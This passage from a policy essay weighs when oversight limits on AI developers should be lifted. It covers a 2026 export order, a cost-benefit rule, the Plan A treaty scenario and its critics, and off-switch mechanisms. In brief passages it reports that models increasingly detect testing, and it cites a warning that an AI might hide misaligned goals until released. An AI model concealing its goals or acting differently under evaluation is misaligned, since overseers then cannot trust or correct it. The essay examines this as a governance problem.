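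The episode showed that a government could stop public access to a model within hours and without a new law. This worked because Anthropic controlled the computers running the models. The same order would have done little to stop access to a model whose weights anyone could download. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the ban also pushed foreign customers towards such models. The Chinese company Z.ai released one the next day and advertised that users anywhere could run it. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the ban can explain at most the timing and marketing of the release.

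The June order applied export law to models already available to the public. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for required testing before release, with a government power to block unsafe models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the government used "exactly that authority" he had endorsed, but a testing law would give a developer a clearer way to get a restriction lifted, because the developer could fix the fault and retake the test.

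### No developer has yet been formally trusted

No overseer is known to have formally found an AI developer trustworthy and then kept that developer's limits in place. None of the main limits on AI developers includes a procedure for making such a finding, whereas the IAEA has one for states.

| Limit | Who can end it | When it ends | Does it vary with trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 | No |
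| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | When OpenAI is confident in its new safeguards | Only with OpenAI's confidence in its own safeguards |
| 2023 White House commitments | Each company | When equivalent regulation is in force | No |
| 2026 White House Accord | Each company can stop complying | No enforceable term | No formal procedure |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI or the assessor | After four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce | OpenAI may widen access |
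| EU duties on general-purpose models | EU legislators | No expiry date | Varies with the model's risk, not the developer's record |
| California's SB 53 | State legislators, or Congress by overriding it | No expiry date | No; duties depend on compute and company size |
| Restriction on Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Withdrawn by 1 July 2026 | Reason for withdrawal unclear |

The lessons from Germany, Japan and the other historical cases therefore remain untested for AI. Anthropic's pledge ended because of competition, not trust. The government withdrew the Fable 5 order, whatever its reason, too soon to have learned much about Anthropic's character. OpenAI faces a lawsuit from the state whose AI law was designed to trust companies first and verify their claims afterwards.

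## Whether limits should outlast trust, and how to end them

No overseer has yet had to decide whether to lift the limits on an AI developer it trusts, so the arguments about doing so are mostly theoretical. The case for keeping the limits has four premises: leaders change, capabilities change, trust may be mistaken, and some losses are permanent. All four are true, but each can be answered, and together they do not justify keeping every limit on every developer.

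### Four premises for keeping a limit

A developer that deserves trust today may not deserve it under its next owner. Even if the same people stay in charge, power may change them, as Patell and Guest warn. But the overseer's leaders change too. A government that can stop any training run passes that power to its successors, who may be worse than anyone running the developer. An overseer can also guard against the most visible changes without keeping the limits in place, by lifting them on the condition that they return if another firm buys the company or the board replaces its chief executive. That condition would not help if the same chief executive slowly became less scrupulous.

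As AI becomes more capable, the reward for abusing trust grows, so the risk of abuse rises even if nobody's intentions change. A fine large enough to deter a company today might not deter it once AI has made it far richer. This is a better argument for limiting dangerous models, whoever makes them, than for limiting a particular developer. A company could then win approval for a model by showing that it was safe, and nobody would have to judge the company's character. But this requires reliable safety tests, and models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested.

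Trust may also be mistaken from the start. In the earlier example, if an overseer suspected half of untrustworthy parties of biding their time, clean inspections could never lower its estimate of the chance that a party was untrustworthy below 11.1 per cent. Spending on safety would not prove a developer trustworthy either. Patell and Guest show that a state planning to exploit its advantage has more to gain from seeming restrained than a peaceful state has, so it will pay just as readily for any gesture that costs the same whatever it does later. A developer might fund a large safety team for the same reason. However, no developer could satisfy an overseer that demanded certainty, and a developer with no hope of release has little reason to do more than the rules require.

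An overseer can't recall published weights or reverse a catastrophe that kills everyone. But keeping a limit can also cause permanent losses. People may die of diseases that a better model would have helped to cure, and a government that used its control of computing to entrench itself might be impossible to remove. The overseer has to compare the size and likelihood of the losses from lifting the limit with those from keeping it.

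### A rule for weighing the premises

A simple way to make the comparison is to keep a limit while

p × L × (1 − r) > c.

Here p is the chance in any one year that the developer would abuse its release, L is the loss if it did, r is the share of that loss the overseer could avert by reimposing the limit, and c is the loss the limit itself causes each year. L and c must be in the same units.

Suppose that p is 0.5 per cent, L is 1,000 and c is 2. These numbers are only illustrative, but p fits the example of clean inspections. It is roughly an 11.1 per cent chance that the developer is biding its time, multiplied by a 4.5 per cent chance each year that such a developer would act.

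| Share of the loss that reimposition averts (r) | Expected loss a year after release | Decision if the limit costs 2 a year | Release only if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Keep | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Keep | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Release | 2% |

If an overseer could avert 90 per cent of the loss from abuse, it could safely release a developer at ten times the probability of abuse it could accept if it could avert none. More inspections could not lower this overseer's estimate of that probability by anywhere near a factor of ten. Reversibility can therefore matter more than trust, and an overseer that wants to release a developer may do better to install an off switch than to watch it for another ten years.

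The value of r also differs between limits on the same developer. It is high for inspections, close to zero for a ban on publishing weights, and in between for a cap on training. An overseer could therefore sensibly relax inspections and keep the ban on publishing weights, without trusting the developer any less.

The rule compares costs one year at a time, which is safe only if the overseer can reverse a release. Suppose that nobody could undo the release (r = 0), and that p is 0.1 per cent under the present managers but will rise to 0.5 per cent when they leave in five years. This year's expected loss is 1, which is less than the limit's yearly cost, so the rule favours release. But over twenty years the expected loss is about 77, while the limit would cost 40. Before a permanent release, the overseer therefore has to consider future managers as well as the present ones.

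The rule also assumes that the limit works. If the developer had a 0.2 per cent chance each year of doing the same harm despite the limit, the limit would remove only 0.3 percentage points of the risk. With r at 0.5, keeping the limit would be worth 1.5 a year, less than its cost.

L, the size of the loss, is the hardest number to agree on. Someone who put it at a million instead of a thousand would keep the limit even at r = 0.9, unless the yearly chance of abuse was below 1 in 50,000. Nobody can estimate such a small chance for an AI developer. People who think AI could cause human extinction will therefore nearly always want to keep the limit. Their underlying disagreement with everyone else is about whether a loss that large is possible.

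### The danger of concentrated power

Much of the case against lasting limits is that c is larger than their supporters think, because whoever controls the world's computing has great power over everyone who needs it. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of their treaty, including the centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers.

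They reply that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power, with very little public oversight. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal authority and control shared between countries. Their reply is most convincing at the start of a treaty and weaker as a reason to keep the controls for decades, because the officials who promised to use them carefully will have left by then.

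*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, tries to avoid both dangers. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies must publish their research but not their model weights, and smaller powers receive a share of the world's computing power in return for joining. The project expects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader.

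Critics called Plan A's chip controls a "global panopticon". The main reply, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compares the controls to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that sell them register with the government and accept inspections, and few other people notice. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would do much the same under Plan A. The blog's author guesses that the chip industry would go from being about as regulated as the average American industry to being more heavily regulated than 95 per cent of American industries.

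The author admits that Plan A has other drawbacks. It would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, and it might tax phones and laptops for a time if the world began making about twice as many. The comparison with medicines also fails for one control. Plan A's chips would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China halt them at any time, whereas drug regulators cannot disable medicines that people already have at home.

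Astral Codex Ten also concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on open weights, without the parts that spread it. This seems the most serious objection, because governments have an obvious motive to do that. A treaty could reduce the danger by delaying the off switch until companies had published their methods and smaller powers had received their chips.

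Limits that bind only some parties also cause resentment, as the Allies found in Germany after 1919. Even South Korea, a close American ally, celebrated the end of its missile ceiling as a recovery of sovereignty. If an overseer trusted a developer but still restricted it more than its competitors, the developer could react the same way. Plan A avoids some of this resentment by setting one ceiling for everyone, though only two governments would control the off switch.

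### Would rivals gain?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject limits of this kind altogether. Their article was published in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey it. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader.

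Dodge and Hochberg also consider meaningful verification almost impossible, because someone can use the same model for legal work and for online fraud on the same day, and an inspector would see no difference. According to a note on their article, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that makes this argument, from a conversation with one of them. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and to deny chips, chip-making tools and cloud computing to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

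Dodge and Hochberg's point about verification, like that of other sceptics, is stronger against limits on how people use AI than against a cap on training. They answer that chips get past controls, citing an alleged fraud in Singapore involving servers with restricted Nvidia chips. But their own policy depends on the same controls, with no inspectors inside China to look for the chips that got through. They also offer the Treaty of Versailles as a precedent for failure, but by their own account the other powers knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to act, so the failure was in enforcement.

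Plan A's defenders reply that a cheat would gain little. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that about 99 per cent of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, so a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. He also thinks that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Dodge and Hochberg unintentionally support him, since they are almost certain that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. If so, faster American progress would also speed up Chinese progress.

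Kokotajlo's first reply is stronger while everyone is still making progress than during a complete pause. Once the open projects stop, as in Gan's model, even a slow secret project can overtake them.

Another defence is that critics should propose something better. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blog's author recalls Kokotajlo describing the plan as "a floor" that rival proposals should beat. This is a fair challenge to Dodge and Hochberg, who cite estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs to AI has a half-life of five to ten years but say little about what would happen after that. But the lack of a better plan does not show that this one would work. Kokotajlo himself gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does.

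### Five ways to end a limit

An overseer that keeps a limit for now still has to decide how the limit will end. The options differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Way of ending | If nobody acts | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The limit ends | The developer knows how long it must wait | An untrustworthy developer can wait too |
| Tested condition | The limit continues | Release depends on evidence | The test may be wrong, and its judges will face pressure |
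| Renewal by vote | The limit ends | The overseer has to keep justifying it | Opponents need only block one vote |
| Staged loosening | The limit stays where it is | Problems can appear while the stakes are low | A patient developer behaves until the last stage |
| Automatic reimposition | The limit returns after a violation | It makes an early release less dangerous | False alarms, and harm that nobody can undo |

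Automatic reimposition takes effect only after a limit has been lifted, so an overseer would add it to one of the other methods. A fixed date is the easiest method to write but also the easiest to exploit. Patell and Guest encounter this problem in a proposal for the United States to hand valuable assets to a third party, which would return them only if the country kept its promise not to use AI against its rivals' survival. If the third party had to return the assets on a set date, an aggressive government could wait, collect them and attack the next day.

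One of their solutions is to start counting the years when the United States reaches a certain level of AI. Its rivals would then have some years of protection in which to catch up or negotiate. For a developer, the equivalent would be a limit that ended five years after it first trained a model of a given capability. The overseer would see how the developer behaved when it had a model worth abusing, which the overseer could not learn from any number of years under a low cap. But the overseer would first have to raise the cap far enough for the developer to train such a model.

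### What evidence could end a pause?

Scher and colleagues prefer to end the restrictions when certain conditions are met rather than on a set date. They suggest that researchers in AI alignment should first have a record of solving the field's problems over several years, and that experts should agree their methods would work on a superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to carry the work forward. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open. Each added condition would give governments another justification for keeping restrictions that they wanted to keep for other reasons.

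Plan A also sets a condition for ending its pause. Development continues under a rising ceiling until the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts at lower cost and much higher speed. Governments then pause until researchers have solved alignment. In the scenario this leads to superintelligence in 2040, but the pause can go on indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade by themselves, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do it in a few years.

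It is hard to know when they have succeeded. Kokotajlo warns of hidden failures, in which an AI realises that its goals differ from its developers' and conceals this until it no longer needs to. The AI may be waiting for release, just as a developer might. A long record of solved problems would not rule this out, because all those solutions would have been for weaker systems with less to gain from deception. Good behaviour therefore can't be enough to end the pause. Governments would probably also need a way to examine what a model is computing, and people who can independently check the AI researchers' conclusions.

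### Votes, exits and stages

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China each a veto, so a government that had come to trust the other's developers could not release them from the limits on its own. Only the Director-General's emergency changes lapse unless the Executive Council approves them. Lapsing by default makes sense for a decision that one official can make alone, but it would be dangerous for the whole treaty, because either country could end the limits by refusing to vote for them.

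A government that could not get the limits changed might leave the treaty. The draft reserves AI chips, and the factories that make them, for members. A country that left could lose its supply of chips, then face sanctions and, if it pursued superintelligence, disruption of its projects. These penalties would frighten a small country more than the United States or China, since those two would lead the enforcement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds despite the treaty and the danger of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. The limits could then end without anyone having become more trustworthy or solved alignment.

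Plan A's rising ceiling is a form of staged loosening. Each increase would give researchers and the public time to find problems before the next, and every developer with enough computing power could reach the same level. A patient developer could still behave well until the final stage and then misbehave, but it would have less to gain with 10 to 15 companies at about the same level than if it were alone in the lead. This reduces L in the decision rule without requiring anyone to judge the developer's character.

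### Making release reversible

Patell and Guest take reimposition furthest. They imagine a system that would automatically lock or damage important American assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. They cite the snapback of United Nations sanctions on Iran as a partial precedent. It is difficult to decide whether anyone should be able to stop the process. A powerful violator may find a way to make that person stop it, but a false alarm could be disastrous if nobody can.

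False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If a developer had a 0.5 per cent chance of abusing its release in a given year, and the system had a 1 per cent chance of going off by mistake that year, about two in three alarms would be false. Patell and Guest note that the system could lock assets for a limited time instead of destroying them, so that people could correct a mistake.

Kokotajlo worries that if the agreement collapsed after several years, countries would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had. Plan A therefore puts America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the other country could quickly seize them. If the agreement failed, each owner would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other could take them, leaving both countries roughly where they started.

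Destroying the chips would not return them exactly to where they started, because the better algorithms would remain. Plan A aims to slow research on algorithms but would make companies publish what they find. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter objected that someone might publish a method efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous, and wanted penalties for spreading such discoveries. Another replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A third pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew of such a method, each could use it in secret. Openness therefore makes cheating easier to notice, but it also makes lifting the limits harder to reverse, and neither Plan A nor its critics offer a solution.

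Patell and Guest suggest a less destructive option, in which the United States could keep many of the chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promises. If it broke them, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement would not need a set date for returning the chips, so nobody could wait for that date. The US might still try to take the chips back by force, and Patell and Guest doubt that governments would agree to put enough at stake.

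A government could do something similar with a company it trusted, and more easily, because a company has no army. It could let the company train models above the cap in a data centre whose power supply the government controlled. The company would get most of the benefit of being released from the cap, and the government could end the arrangement within hours by cutting the power. The government would still have to stop the company from copying the models elsewhere, so it would need to keep the ban on publishing weights and the inspections that enforce it.
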